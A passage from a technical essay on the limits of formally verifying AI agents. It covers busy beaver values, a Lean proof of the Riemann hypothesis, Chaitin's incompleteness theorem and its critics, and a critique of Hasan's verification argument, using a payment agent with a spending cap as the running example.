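If ZF is sound, it cannot determine BB(215). If ZF could prove the true value, it could also prove its own consistency, by running the 215-state machine for that many steps and showing that it had not stopped. The smallest n for which ZF cannot determine BB(n) lies between 6 and 215. Aaronson, a computer scientist, conjectured that it is at most 20, and later suggested in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that it might be 7, 8 or 9.

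Practical agents are much larger than 215 states, so no useful limit on an agent's size would guarantee that ZF can settle its behaviour. But the records don't show how often ZF fails to settle a program's behaviour, because people designed these machines to make it fail. A large program can also have a short proof, as the payment agent does.

### Unprovable and unproved

BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still described the Busy Beaver value for six-state machines as unsolved in late November 2026. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, which repeatedly applies a simple arithmetical rule to a number and stops only if a certain imbalance arises. Nobody has proved that Antihydra runs forever, or shown that ZF cannot prove it. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a clear rise in the number of other six-state machines solved in September 2026, largely thanks to AI solvers.

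The Riemann hypothesis shows how a program can move from unproved to proved. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, as a statement about where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. It has many consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that it is equivalent to a claim a computer can test one number at a time. For every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than

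e^γ × n × ln(ln n),

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and e^γ is about 1.781. The divisors of 10,000, for example, add up to 24,211, and the bound is about 39,500.

Suppose an agent tests these numbers in order and transfers 1,001 units if it ever finds one that fails. It keeps to its cap if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Researchers have built small machines on the same principle. In *Three announcements* (2016), Aaronson reported one with 744 states. In *The Riemann Hypothesis in Computer Science* (2018), Matiyasevich restated the hypothesis as the claim that a particular machine with 24 registers and 128 instructions never halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists a 95-state version that Google DeepMind produced in October 2026.

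Until November 2026, nobody could prove that such an agent was safe. It would have run year after year without paying anything, just as the searcher would. Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved is the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

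Together with Robin's theorem, this proves that the agent never breaks its cap. The proof required no change to the agent's code or the rules of Lean. In contrast, T cannot prove that the searcher is safe, as long as T is consistent.

Some mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Maksym Radziwill of New York University objects that it does not answer the question "why?" This is a serious objection in mathematics, but a company that only wants to know whether its agent will overspend does not need the explanation.

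A statement is provable or unprovable only relative to a particular theory. Lean's logic is stronger than ZF, so a proof in Lean does not by itself show that ZF or Peano arithmetic can prove the same statement. BusyBeaverWiki makes this point about the Rocq proof of the fifth busy beaver value, although that proof's methods turned out to need nothing beyond ZF.

If somebody shows that a theory T can neither prove nor refute that an agent keeps to its payment cap, then the agent does keep to it, because T could prove any breach from a record of the run. Before November 2026, showing that ZF could not settle the Riemann hypothesis would likewise have proved the hypothesis true. Showing that T cannot settle a question of this kind requires assumptions that go beyond T. For the 215-state machine, the assumption is that ZF is consistent, which is equivalent to the machine never stopping.

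Whether a program halts can remain unproved for decades. BusyBeaverWiki lists a machine, described by James Randels in a 1965 dissertation, that stops only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Nobody could prove that it runs forever until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, was still listed as an open problem at the end of October 2026. Leng (2024) used Lean to verify a machine that stops only if the conjecture is false, and reduced the machine to 25 states. An agent that overspends if it finds an exception to the conjecture could be unsafe, safe with a proof in T that nobody has found, or safe with no proof in T. If a computer searched T's proofs for a year and found nothing, all three would still be possible.

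## Chaitin's theorem and what it measures

In 1974 Gregory Chaitin published an incompleteness theorem about simple statements of the form "this string of bits has no short description". Almost all of these statements are true, but any given theory proves only finitely many of them. Chaitin suggested that this is because a theory cannot prove a theorem containing more information than its axioms. His incompleteness theorem is correct, but the explanation is wrong, at least as he first put it. The distinction matters to anyone who applies the theorem elsewhere, as Hasan does to AI safety verification.

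### Kolmogorov complexity

In a fixed programming language, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that takes no input, outputs x and stops. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) gives the example of 000101 repeated a million times. This string is six million bits long, but a one-line program can print it. K(x) is never much larger than the length of x, because a program can contain x and print it.

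The choice of programming language matters little for long strings. According to the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, the lengths of the shortest Lisp and Python programs for a string differ by at most a constant, because one can write an interpreter for either language in the other. The constant may be large, but it is the same for every string.

Counting shows that most strings cannot be printed by a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 programs of fewer than n bits, and each prints at most one string. So at least one n-bit string cannot be printed by a shorter program. By the same count, fewer than one string in 1,024 can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. If you toss a coin a million times and record the results as bits, the chance that the string's complexity is at least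 999,990 is over 99.9 percent.

If K(x) is at most n, this is easy to prove, because some program of at most n bits prints x and a record of its run is the proof. Proving that K(x) is greater than n requires showing that no program of at most n bits prints x. Some of these programs run forever, and a theory may be unable to prove that they do.

### The proof

Chaitin proved that for every sound formal theory T with enough arithmetic to describe programs, there is a number c such that T proves no statement of the form K(x) > c. The smallest such c is T's characteristic constant.

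The proof uses a program that does the following, for some fixed number n:

1. List T's proofs, shortest first.
2. Stop at the first one that proves K(x) > n for some string x.
3. Print that x.

Suppose everything in this program except the number n takes 10,000 bits. Writing n = 20,000 in binary takes another 15 bits, so the program is 10,015 bits long.

If T proved K(x) > 20,000 for some string x, the program would eventually find such a proof and print the string in it. That string's complexity would then be at most 10,015 bits, the length of the program, so T would have proved something false. A sound T therefore contains no such proof, and the program searches forever.

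The argument works only if n is large. With n = 5,000, the program would be 10,013 bits long, and it could print a string of complexity 6,000 without contradiction. But n takes up only about log₂ n bits of the program, so when n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits.

Chaitin modelled the proof on G. G. Berry's paradox about the first number that nobody can name in under a billion words. The paradox is that this description names the number in far fewer words. Chaitin replaced the vague idea of naming with programs and proofs, and the paradox disappears because the search for a proof never ends.

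The first step requires that a program can check T's proofs, which rules out taking every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom. The second step requires that T's language can express K(x) > n, which the language of basic arithmetic can do. The estimate of the program's length requires that T's axioms and rules fit into the 10,000 bits. Running time doesn't count towards the program's length, so it doesn't matter how long the search would take.

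The argument needs T to be sound only to reach the contradiction, and only for statements of the form K(x) > n. Consistency is enough if T can reproduce the program's run, because T would then also prove that K(x) is at most 10,015 and so contradict itself. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (Coquand, 2026) shows this in detail with a proof that Claude wrote for the proof assistant Agda. For a weak theory of arithmetic and a particular number L, the proof gives a procedure that turns any proof of K(x) > L into a proof of 0 = 1. The procedure works whether or not the theory is consistent, and consistency is needed only to conclude that no proof of K(x) > L exists.

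T can still prove that at least one string of 20,001 bits has a complexity above 20,000, because the counting argument is simple arithmetic. But T cannot prove this of any particular string.

### Halting and Omega

The 10,000 bits in the example include a description of T, so a theory with a longer description has a higher limit. Chaitin shows that if a program of n bits lists T's theorems, then T can prove K(x) > m only when m is less than n + c, where c depends on the programming language but not on T.

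Chaitin derives a similar limit for the halting problem. For every sound theory T specified in n bits, there is a program of at most n + c bits (with a different c) such that T proves neither that it halts nor that it doesn't. Otherwise a program could use T to find all the halting programs up to that length, run them, and print a string that none of them prints. The string's complexity would then exceed the length of the program that printed it, which is impossible.

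A concrete example is the searcher, the agent that looks for a contradiction in T, modified to stop if it finds one. Its program is little more than a description of T, and T cannot prove that it never stops. T may still be able to settle whether particular, much longer programs stop, but the limit rules out settling this for every program of a given length.

About n bits of axioms are enough to settle which programs of up to n bits halt. For example, there are 15 programs of up to 3 bits, including the empty one. Suppose an axiom states that exactly nine of them halt. We can run all 15 in parallel until nine have halted, and we then know that the other six never will. The number of halting programs is between 0 and 15, so writing it down takes only four bits, whereas a list of which programs halt would take 15.

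The number Ω (Omega) contains the same information in another form. *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (Chaitin, 1982) defines it as the probability that a computer halts if coin tosses determine each bit of its program. Ω is the sum of 1/2ᵏ over all halting programs, where k is the program's length in bits. If the only halting programs were 1 and 00, the sum would be 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

The definition of Ω requires a language in which no program is the beginning of another. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, notes that without this rule the strings 0, 1 and 00 would make Ω 5/4, which is too large to be a probability. The rule excludes this set because 00 begins with 0. Salehi and two co-authors argue that even with the rule, Ω is not the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. It is the probability that an endless series of coin tosses begins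 with a halting program. The results about halting hold under either description.

The first n bits of Ω determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Suppose we run all programs in parallel and add 1/2ᵏ to a running total whenever a k-bit program halts. The total rises towards Ω and eventually reaches the number given by Ω's first n bits. After that, less than 1/2ⁿ remains to be added. A program of up to n bits would add at least 1/2ⁿ if it halted, so any that is still running at that point will never halt.

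A theory that proved the first m bits of Ω could therefore determine which programs of up to m bits halt. By the limit on halting, a theory specified in n bits can do this only if m is at most about n, so it can prove at most about the first n bits of Ω. Calude and Jürgensen show in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* (2005) that the theory can determine only finitely many bits of Ω, even if they need not be consecutive.

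The bits of Ω would be the most compact axioms possible for deciding which programs halt. But Chaitin calls such a perfect axiom useless, because deducing anything from it takes far too long. One has to wait for the slowest halting program to finish, and the busy beaver numbers measure how long that can take.

Ω has also attracted some extravagant claims. Martin Gardner said in the title of a 1979 article that the number "bids fair to hold the mysteries of the universe". Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, replies that anyone who could decide the halting problem could also compute Ω, so Ω is no harder than a problem Turing had already shown to be unsolvable. If Peano arithmetic had an extra axiom for every program that never halts, stating that the program never halts, it could prove the value of every digit of Ω. It still couldn't prove a fairly simple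 theorem of combinatorics that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington published in 1977.

### Ten pounds of axioms

Chaitin wrote in 1982 that he would like to be able to say that nobody can derive a twenty-pound theorem from "ten pounds of axioms". If this were true, one could show that a statement was unprovable just by weighing it. Salehi calls this idea Chaitin's heuristic principle.

The principle is false if a theorem's weight is its Kolmogorov complexity. In a 1996 paper that Salehi quotes, Fallis observes that any theory with arithmetic proves 1 = 1, 2 = 2, 3 = 3 and so on. Only finitely many sentences have a complexity below any given limit, so all but finitely many of these theorems are more complex than the theory that proves them. For example, if n is the million coin tosses read as a number, the sentence "n = n" has a complexity of roughly a million bits but a one-line proof.

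Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, blames the slogan on a confusion between using words and mentioning them. We use the word "Boston" when we say that Boston has hundreds of thousands of inhabitants, and mention it when we say that "Boston" has six letters. The slogan compares the complexity of the axioms as text with the complexity that the theorem asserts. The two kinds of complexity are easy to confuse because, when K(x) > m is true and m is large, the statement asserts a large complexity and is also a complex text, since it contains x. When n is complex, "n = n" is also a complex text, but it doesn't assert any complexity, and the theory can prove it.

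The slogan also assumes that the complexity of a theory's axioms measures its power. Raatikainen's counterexample is a theory whose axioms are an enormous, patternless collection of equations of the form n = n. It is very complex but almost useless, and all of it follows from the single axiom that everything equals itself. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory appears to have simpler axioms than some far weaker theories of arithmetic.

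Michiel van Lambalgen, who introduced the term "characteristic constant", argued in 1989 against using this constant to measure a theory's power. He showed that infinitely many theories of increasing strength between Peano arithmetic and set theory have the same characteristic constant. If the constant measured information, one of these theories could prove strictly more than another while containing no more information.

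### What determines the characteristic constant

Raatikainen shows that the constant depends heavily on how one numbers Turing machines. He defines K(x) as the number of the first machine that prints x, instead of as a program's length, and then changes the numbering.

He gives the number 0 to a machine that searches T's proofs for one showing that some x has complexity above 0 in the new numbering, and prints that x. The machine's instructions refer to a numbering that depends on the machine itself, but a theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that such a machine exists. If T proved that some x had complexity above 0, machine 0 would find such a proof and print the x in it, which would then have complexity 0. So a sound T proves no such statement, and its characteristic constant is 0. If T is standard set theory, every weaker theory, including very weak theories of arithmetic, also has the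 constant 0 in this numbering.

A different numbering of the machines can make the constant as large as one likes. Raatikainen assigns the number 1 to a machine that prints T's axioms, the numbers from 2 up to some enormous n to machines that obviously do nothing, and n + 1 to a machine that prints 1. T can then prove K(1) > n, although the complexity of its axioms is only 1.

Chaitin's theorem still holds under these numberings. Moving finitely many machines to different numbers changes K by at most a constant, so there is still a limit of the form n + c. But c can be so large that the size of the theory hardly matters. Raatikainen grants that his numberings are bizarre, but replies that there is no special reason to call any one numbering the natural one.

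His account of where the constant comes from applies to any numbering. Let e be the number of the first machine that never prints anything, although T cannot prove this. To prove K(x) > e, T would have to rule out that machine e prints x, and it can't. Raatikainen (2001) added in *Re*, a message to a logic mailing list, that T must also be unable to prove what the machine would print if it halted. Consider a machine that looks for a contradiction in T and prints 0 if it finds one. T can prove that this machine never prints 5, even though it cannot prove that the machine never halts.

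A theory's characteristic constant depends on the first machine that runs forever without the theory being able to prove it, and adding an axiom that this machine never halts can raise the constant. Raatikainen starts with Robinson arithmetic, which is too weak to prove that a + b always equals b + a. He adds finitely many true axioms, each stating that a specific machine never halts, until the constant is higher than that of second-order arithmetic, a theory strong enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. The enlarged theory still proves "hardly any mathematical results".

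Chaitin's proof gives only an upper limit for the constant. No method can compute the exact value for every theory. Such a method would let people keep adding the missing axiom about the next machine and eventually list all the machines that never halt, which would solve the halting problem. In 2001 Raatikainen wrote that nobody knew whether Peano arithmetic and standard set theory have different constants in the usual numberings.

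### Attempts to save the slogan

Calude and Jürgensen tried to save the principle by replacing a sentence's complexity with its complexity minus its length, which they call δ. The sentence "n = n" then has a low δ for every n, because its complexity is high only when the sentence is long. They announced a theorem that for every sound theory with enough arithmetic, there is a number N such that none of the theory's theorems has a δ above N. They also concluded that as sentences get longer, the proportion of true ones that the theory can prove tends to zero.

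Salehi found a counterexample. For any sentence S, every theory with ordinary logic proves "if 0 = 1, then S", because anything follows from a contradiction. The added words are always the same, so they change δ by at most a fixed amount. If S has a large enough δ, the whole sentence also has a δ above N, even though it is provable.

The counterexample needs sentences with an arbitrarily large δ. Salehi takes their existence from a corollary by Calude and Jürgensen, but that corollary is about strings in general, and most strings are not grammatical sentences. If δ had an upper limit for grammatical sentences, the counterexample would fail, but the theorem would then exclude nothing, because no sentence would have a large enough δ. Calude and Jürgensen's own proof suggests that there is such a limit, since it relies only on grammatical constraints that unprovable sentences satisfy as well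 as theorems. The rescue fails whether or not the limit exists. The claim about proportions also fails, because every sentence can be turned into a provable one that is only a few characters longer.

Before Salehi's paper, Grenet's *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* (2009) built on the idea by looking for other measures that satisfy the principle. Salehi constructs one by numbering all the sentences of a language and adding 1/2ⁿ to a theory's weight for each sentence n that it proves. A theory proves everything that its theorems prove, so it never proves anything heavier than itself. Two theories have the same weight only if they prove the same sentences.

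But to calculate a theory's weight on this scale, you must already know what the theory proves. Salehi shows that no computable scale could have both properties. A sentence is a truth of logic exactly when its negation is equivalent to a contradiction. On such a scale, the negation would weigh the same as a contradiction in exactly those cases. An algorithm that computed weights could therefore recognise all the truths of logic, and no algorithm can do that.

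Chaitin retreated in 1992, before Fallis and Raatikainen published their criticisms. He pointed out that theorems such as "N + 1 = 1 + N" can be as complex as one likes. He first suggested that nobody can both prove a theorem much more complex than the axioms and know that it is. He then proposed that axioms of complexity N cannot yield a theorem asserting that a specific object has a complexity substantially greater than N, a wording he called "totally unobjectionable". As Salehi notes, this is just Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. It limits only theorems asserting that a specific object is complex.

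## Whether specifications that do not mention complexity escape the limits

Chaitin's theorem concerns only statements of the form K(x) > n, and most specifications do not have that form. For example, "The agent never transfers more than 1,000 units a day" is about money and does not mention program length. People sometimes take the theorem to mean that an agent, or a verifier, cannot prove anything about a system more complex than itself. That misreading would leave little room for formal proofs about AI, because a proof checker can be a few hundred lines long while a large language model has billions of weights.

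### Agents weighed in kilograms

One informal sketch of self-improving AI applies Chaitin's metaphor of "ten pounds of axioms" to agents. An agent starts as a 10 kg program and learns 10 kg of facts about the world. At 20 kg, it can prove theorems about how a new 12 kg agent will behave. Once the old agent has proved the new one trustworthy, it hands over its data and shuts down. It could not have reasoned about the new agent together with another 8 kg of data, because the two would weigh 20 kg, as much as the old agent itself. The sketch also suggests that people can usually tell whether the programs they care about will halt because those programs are light compared with the theories people use.

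Critics replied that some very light programs resist analysis. The six-state Antihydra is one.

They also asked where the extra information would come from. An agent can run programs and see which of them halt, but it can't observe that a program will run forever. If observation could reliably show this for every program that never halts, it would solve the halting problem. The sketch's author answered that a program which has run for a very long time, and seems stuck in an endless recursion, probably won't halt. Such behaviour is reasonable evidence but not proof, and it can be misleading, as with the five-state busy beaver, which does eventually halt.

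Another critic thought the upgrade was pointless, because an agent that can prove all this about its successor is already more powerful than the successor. The author replied that the successor would learn faster from the same data, which may be true, but Kolmogorov complexity does not measure speed.

The sketch also gets the logic backwards. By Chaitin's limit on halting, a theory that settles whether each program up to a given length halts must have a complexity of about that length. The sketch needs the converse, that a more complex agent can settle more programs. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on self-improving minds, rejects this step as a non sequitur, because "swallowing a bucket of random bits" also raises an agent's complexity without teaching it any mathematics. Its author would be astonished if a 500-state machine solved the halting problem even for all machines of up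 to 50 states.

Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how intricate something is. The essay describes a hypothetical program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. However elaborate the winner's biology, its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of that program. A few million random changes to its genes would make its Kolmogorov complexity much higher, even though they would probably kill the organism.

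### Hasan's argument, step by step

Hasan applies a similar idea to verifiers. Vassilev's earlier *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) applies Chaitin's form of Gödel's theorem to AI guardrails. Its unprovable statement is also a lower bound on program length.

Hasan encodes a single interaction as a string x, which contains an input z, an output y and a policy Π. The statement P(x) means that y satisfies Π on input z. For the payment agent, z could be the day's payments so far, y the next payment, and Π the cap.

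The argument assumes what Hasan calls richness, which means that there is a number d such that, for infinitely many lengths m, at least 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ of the m-bit strings are compliant. With d = 10, at least one string in 1,024 is compliant at those lengths. This is plausible when inputs vary a lot and the policy leaves the agent plenty of freedom. It fails for a policy that requires the output to repeat the input, because compliant strings become rarer as they get longer, but even that policy has compliant instances of arbitrarily high complexity.

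Fewer than 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ strings have a complexity below m − d, so at least one compliant string of length m has a complexity of m − d or more. This step correctly shows that there is no upper limit on how complex a compliant instance can be.

The main theorem is that, for every sound theory T that can express these statements and every sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". Hasan proves it as Chaitin did, with a program that searches for such a theorem and prints the x in it. The theorem is true, but it doesn't depend on the policy. If T proved "P(x) and K(x) > n", it would also prove K(x) > n, which Chaitin's theorem already rules out, whether P(x) describes the policy or means "x contains an even number of 1s".

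Hasan then draws the corollary that no such theory can certify all the compliant instances whose complexity exceeds a given bound. But T only has to prove P(x) to certify an instance x. The theorem shows that T cannot prove P(x) together with a claim about x's complexity, which doesn't imply that T cannot prove P(x) alone. For example, T can prove that a long series of coin tosses has an even number of heads by counting them, but it cannot also prove that the series has a complexity above 20,000 bits.

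Chaitin's method does not produce a contradiction when applied to P(x) alone. A short program can search T's proofs for the first one that proves a statement of the form P(x), print that x, and stop. The printed string is compliant and has low complexity, which is consistent with the proof because P(x) does not mention complexity.

DeLancey makes the same distinction in *Incompressibility and Incompleteness*, noting that a simple theory can tell whether a very complex number is odd or even, and concludes that the limit applies to complex properties and not to complex objects. This is nearly right, but the property "K(x) > n" can be defined in one line. It is hard to prove because some of the programs that a proof must rule out run forever.

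### Why a finite check always yields a proof

If a program can decide in finitely many steps whether any given instance complies, T proves P(x) for every compliant x, however complex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every consistent theory containing Robinson arithmetic can express any decidable property so that it proves every true instance and refutes every false one.

The Open Logic Project's *Σ1 completeness* builds the proof from small steps. Robinson arithmetic can compute any particular sum or product and compare the results, so it can settle a claim such as "each of the first 50 payments is at most 1,000" with 50 separate comparisons. The same method works for any sentence in which every "for all" and "there is" has a stated upper limit. If some number has a property of this kind, the theory can prove that such a number exists by exhibiting it. The claim "the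 check stops on x and returns 'compliant'" has this last form because a number can encode the complete record of the run.

Hasan's application is a self-driving car, and one of the policies is a minimum stopping distance. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the nearest obstacle is 55 metres away, T can prove in a few lines that the car has enough room to stop. The record of the scene may include millions of bits of camera noise, which make x extremely complex, but the policy doesn't depend on that noise.

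The wording of P matters, though. If T is consistent, "this payment is within the cap and T is consistent" is true of exactly the same payments as "this payment is within the cap". But T cannot prove the longer statement about any payment, because doing so would also prove T's consistency. A developer should therefore define compliance by the check itself.

Some policies have no finite check. Let y be the text of a program, and let Π require that this program never overspends. Hasan's corollary is true for this policy, by Gödel's reasoning. A computer can list all the instances that T proves compliant, but no computer can list all the compliant instances, so T must miss some. Exempting instances below a certain complexity doesn't change this, because there are only finitely many of them and a program could contain them as a table. This argument needs neither the richness assumption nor the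 theorem about K(x). An unprovable instance also need not be complex. For example, the searcher is a short program that looks for a contradiction in T and overspends if it finds one.

Hasan also writes that some safe configurations "cannot be certified by any fixed formal verifier", which reverses the order of the quantifiers. Each theory leaves some true statements unproved, but any true statement can be proved in some sound theory, since one can add it as an axiom. This is no practical help to someone who doesn't know whether the statement is true, but it means that each safe configuration can be certified by some sound verifier.

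Hasan proposes attaching a proof of P(x) to each output, so that the recipient only has to check the proof. This does not extend what T can certify. If T cannot prove P(x), there is no T-proof to attach, and if it can, a search through T's proofs would eventually find one. The developer could use a stronger theory for the attached proofs, but the recipient would then have to trust that theory's axioms.

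Hasan suggests succinct cryptographic proofs, which let a recipient quickly confirm that a given computation produced a given result. They suit policies that a finite check can verify, the same policies for which the corollary is false. Attaching proofs still makes sense because finding a proof can take far longer than checking it. But that reason concerns computing time, and Hasan presents the theorem as independent of computational resources.

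### An agent with a trillion random bits

Suppose the company gives the payment agent's proposing component a file of a trillion random bits, about 125 gigabytes. The component reads ten bits at a time as a number from 0 to 1,023 and proposes to pay that amount. About one proposal in 45 is above 1,000 and would break the cap by itself.

The agent's program, including the file, almost certainly has a complexity of nearly a trillion bits. The chance that the file's complexity falls short of its length by more than 1,000 bits is less than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. No ordinary theory can prove that the complexity is anywhere near that high. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* suppose, for illustration, that standard set theory has a complexity of 5,000 bits. It then couldn't prove that any string has a complexity above roughly 5,000 bits, although most 6,000-bit strings do. *Around Kolmogorov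 complexity* (2015) roughly estimates that the limit is at most 100,000 bits, or a ten-millionth of the file's length, under most natural choices of theory and programming language.

The proof that the agent keeps to its cap stays the same because no step in it refers to how the component chooses amounts. T proves once that the cap holds for every component behind the check, and then applies that result to this component.

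The last line of the resulting proof contains the agent's full text, so the proof is as complex as the agent. The verifier can still be a short program, because it receives the agent's trillion bits as input and copies them into the proof. It certifies the agent by confirming that every payment passes through the check. It has to read all 125 gigabytes, but it doesn't have to store them in its own code or find a shorter description of them.

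Whether an agent is complex and whether T can prove it safe are separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

| Agent | T proves that it keeps to the cap | T cannot prove that it keeps to the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short program | The payment agent with a simple component | The searcher |
| Program with a trillion random bits | The payment agent with the random file | The searcher with the same file, which it never opens |

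The size of a trained model's network is therefore no evidence that a proof is impossible, nor does it make a proof likely. The payment agent has a short proof because its designer put a simple check between the component and the money, but no such check exists for many of the properties people want from a model.

### Specifications that conceal a complexity claim

Chaitin's theorem does apply to some specifications, including some whose wording contains nothing about complexity:

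| Specification | What a proof has to show |
| --- | --- |
| "This encryption key has no pattern" | No much shorter program prints the key |
| "The agent contains no unnecessary code" | No shorter program behaves the same way |
| "No simple rule predicts the agent's inspections" | No program of up to n bits prints the schedule |

If the key is a million bits long and "no pattern" means a complexity of at least 999,000 bits, the specification is far beyond what T can prove. For a short key, such as one of 256 bits, Chaitin's theorem alone doesn't exclude a proof. But the proof would still have to rule out every program of up to the chosen length, and some of these may run for an enormous time before they print anything.

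The company could instead specify how the agent makes the key. T can prove by simple counting that at most one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of all million-bit strings has a complexity below 999,000. If the agent makes its keys by tossing a fair coin a million times, the chance of getting a key with complexity that low is negligible. The proof then covers the method, but it relies on the empirical assumption that the coin is fair.

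A variation on Chaitin's proof covers the ban on unnecessary code. Suppose T could prove that some agent p is longer than 20,000 bits and that no shorter program behaves the same way. A program could search for the first such proof and then run p. If the search and the code to run p take about 10,000 bits, this program behaves like p and is much shorter, so T has proved something false. A sound T can therefore prove this kind of minimality for only finitely many agents. Proving that an agent always produces the smallest possible archive of a file would require a similar proof for each archive.

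An agent's program and the inputs it has received are always enough to reconstruct what it did. So if a short program without random inputs produces an inspection schedule, some short rule predicts that schedule, however erratic it looks. The unpredictability has to come from outside the agent, and then T cannot prove that the particular schedule is unpredictable once n is large.

Specifications have to avoid large lower bounds on complexity, but upper bounds cause none of these difficulties. The requirement "Every report can be regenerated by a program of at most 1,000 bits" explicitly limits program length, yet whenever a report meets it, T can prove that it does from the run of one suitable program.

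### Limiting the running time

A time limit makes these lower bounds decidable. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. To check whether Kᵗ(x) > n, one can run every program of up to n bits for t steps and see whether any prints x. This procedure always ends, because there are finitely many programs and each runs for at most t steps, so T can prove every true statement of the form Kᵗ(x) > n. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes the same procedure as a way to approximate ordinary complexity from above.

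The time limit makes the question decidable, but running every program becomes impractical as the programs get longer. There are about two million programs of up to 20 bits, and running each for a million steps takes two trillion steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. For programs of up to 100 bits, the number of runs is about 2.5 × 10³⁰, which is far too many to carry out.

Chaitin's contradiction doesn't return when programs are given a time limit. A program can search for the first million-bit string that no program of fewer than a million bits prints within a trillion steps. Such a string exists because there are more million-bit strings than shorter programs. The searching program may be only a few thousand bits long, and it prints the string. But it has to try all the programs of fewer than a million bits first, which takes vastly more than a trillion steps, so it doesn't print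 the string within the limit. *Are Random Axioms Useful?* (Shen, 2011) uses strings of this kind to show that time-bounded complexity can be very high while ordinary complexity is low.

The specification with a time limit is therefore weaker than the original, but this is probably acceptable for the inspection schedule, since a warehouse manager who wants to predict the next visit has limited computing power. "No program of up to n bits prints the schedule within t steps" describes that threat better than a claim about programs with unlimited running time.

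To make the ban on unnecessary code decidable, the company must limit the inputs as well as the time. The requirement then becomes that no shorter program gives the same answers, within t steps, to every input of up to m bits. An agent could meet this requirement and still contain code that makes no difference on any input, if all the shorter programs that match its answers are too slow.

### Claims about all future behaviour

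Hasan's P(x) covers one completed interaction, whereas a company usually wants to know that every future interaction will comply. T can prove for each individual step that the searcher pays nothing, by decoding the number examined at that step and checking that it isn't a proof of 0 = 1. But T cannot prove that the searcher never pays.

A specification that does not mention complexity escapes Chaitin's theorem, but a universal claim about an agent's future behaviour remains subject to Gödel's and Rice's theorems. Such a claim can still be proved for some agents. For example, if an agent runs a finite check on each output before releasing it, there is a short proof that every output it releases passes the check.

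Shen gives an extreme example of the failure that does not mention complexity. A standard self-referential construction produces a program p such that, for any other program, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that p behaves differently from it. In fact p runs forever and prints nothing, since if it stopped, Peano arithmetic could prove what it printed. If a company paid out whatever p printed, it would never pay anything, but Peano arithmetic could not prove that the payment would not be 1,001 units. Chaitin's theorem follows because, for any given string, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that p does not print it. Shen concludes that complexity is "not very essential" to the result.

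Statements about complexity and universal claims about behaviour are equally powerful as axioms. Shen adds to Peano arithmetic the true complexity of every string, and shows that the enlarged theory proves every true universal statement of arithmetic. Suppose we know the complexity of every string of up to n bits. We can run all programs in parallel until each of these strings has been produced by a program whose length equals the string's complexity. Call the number of steps this takes t. If a program stopped after more than t steps, we could use its running time to find a string of complexity n, so the program can't be much shorter than n bits. Any much shorter program that is still running after t steps will therefore never stop. With n large enough, this settles whether the searcher meets its specification, which mentions only payments.

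No program can list all those axioms, but a company could easily obtain some that are almost certainly true. It could toss a coin n times, call the result r, and add the axiom that K(r) is at least n − 1,000. Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, prove that this is safe but almost useless. Peano arithmetic can prove that at most one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the possible strings makes the axiom false. If the axioms for a larger share of strings each implied "the searcher keeps to its cap", Peano arithmetic could prove that statement without any new axiom, because at least one of those axioms would have to be true. It can't, so the chance that a random axiom helps is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

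Random axioms may still make some proofs much shorter. Axioms about carefully chosen strings are much more powerful, because one suitable axiom for each length n is enough to prove every true universal statement. But no program can choose all these strings, since the resulting theory would be one that Gödel's first theorem rules out.

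## Which kinds of behavioural property can be proved

"The agent never exceeds its cap" and "the agent eventually answers every bill" both concern an endless run, but their logical forms differ, and this affects what a sound theory T can prove about them. Adding an output check to any agent makes it provably keep to the cap, and doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that would have kept to it anyway. Nothing comparable works for the second property, because some agents always answer even though no program that behaves the same way can be proved in T to always answer.

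### Four forms of specification

| Form | Example | If it is true, does T always prove it? | If it is false, does T always refute it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded | "In its next 100 steps, the agent pays at most 1,000 units" | Yes | Yes |
| Existence | "At some point the agent refuses a bill" | Yes | No |
| Universal | "The agent never exceeds its cap" | No | Yes |
| For every, there is | "For every request there is eventually a reply" | No | No |

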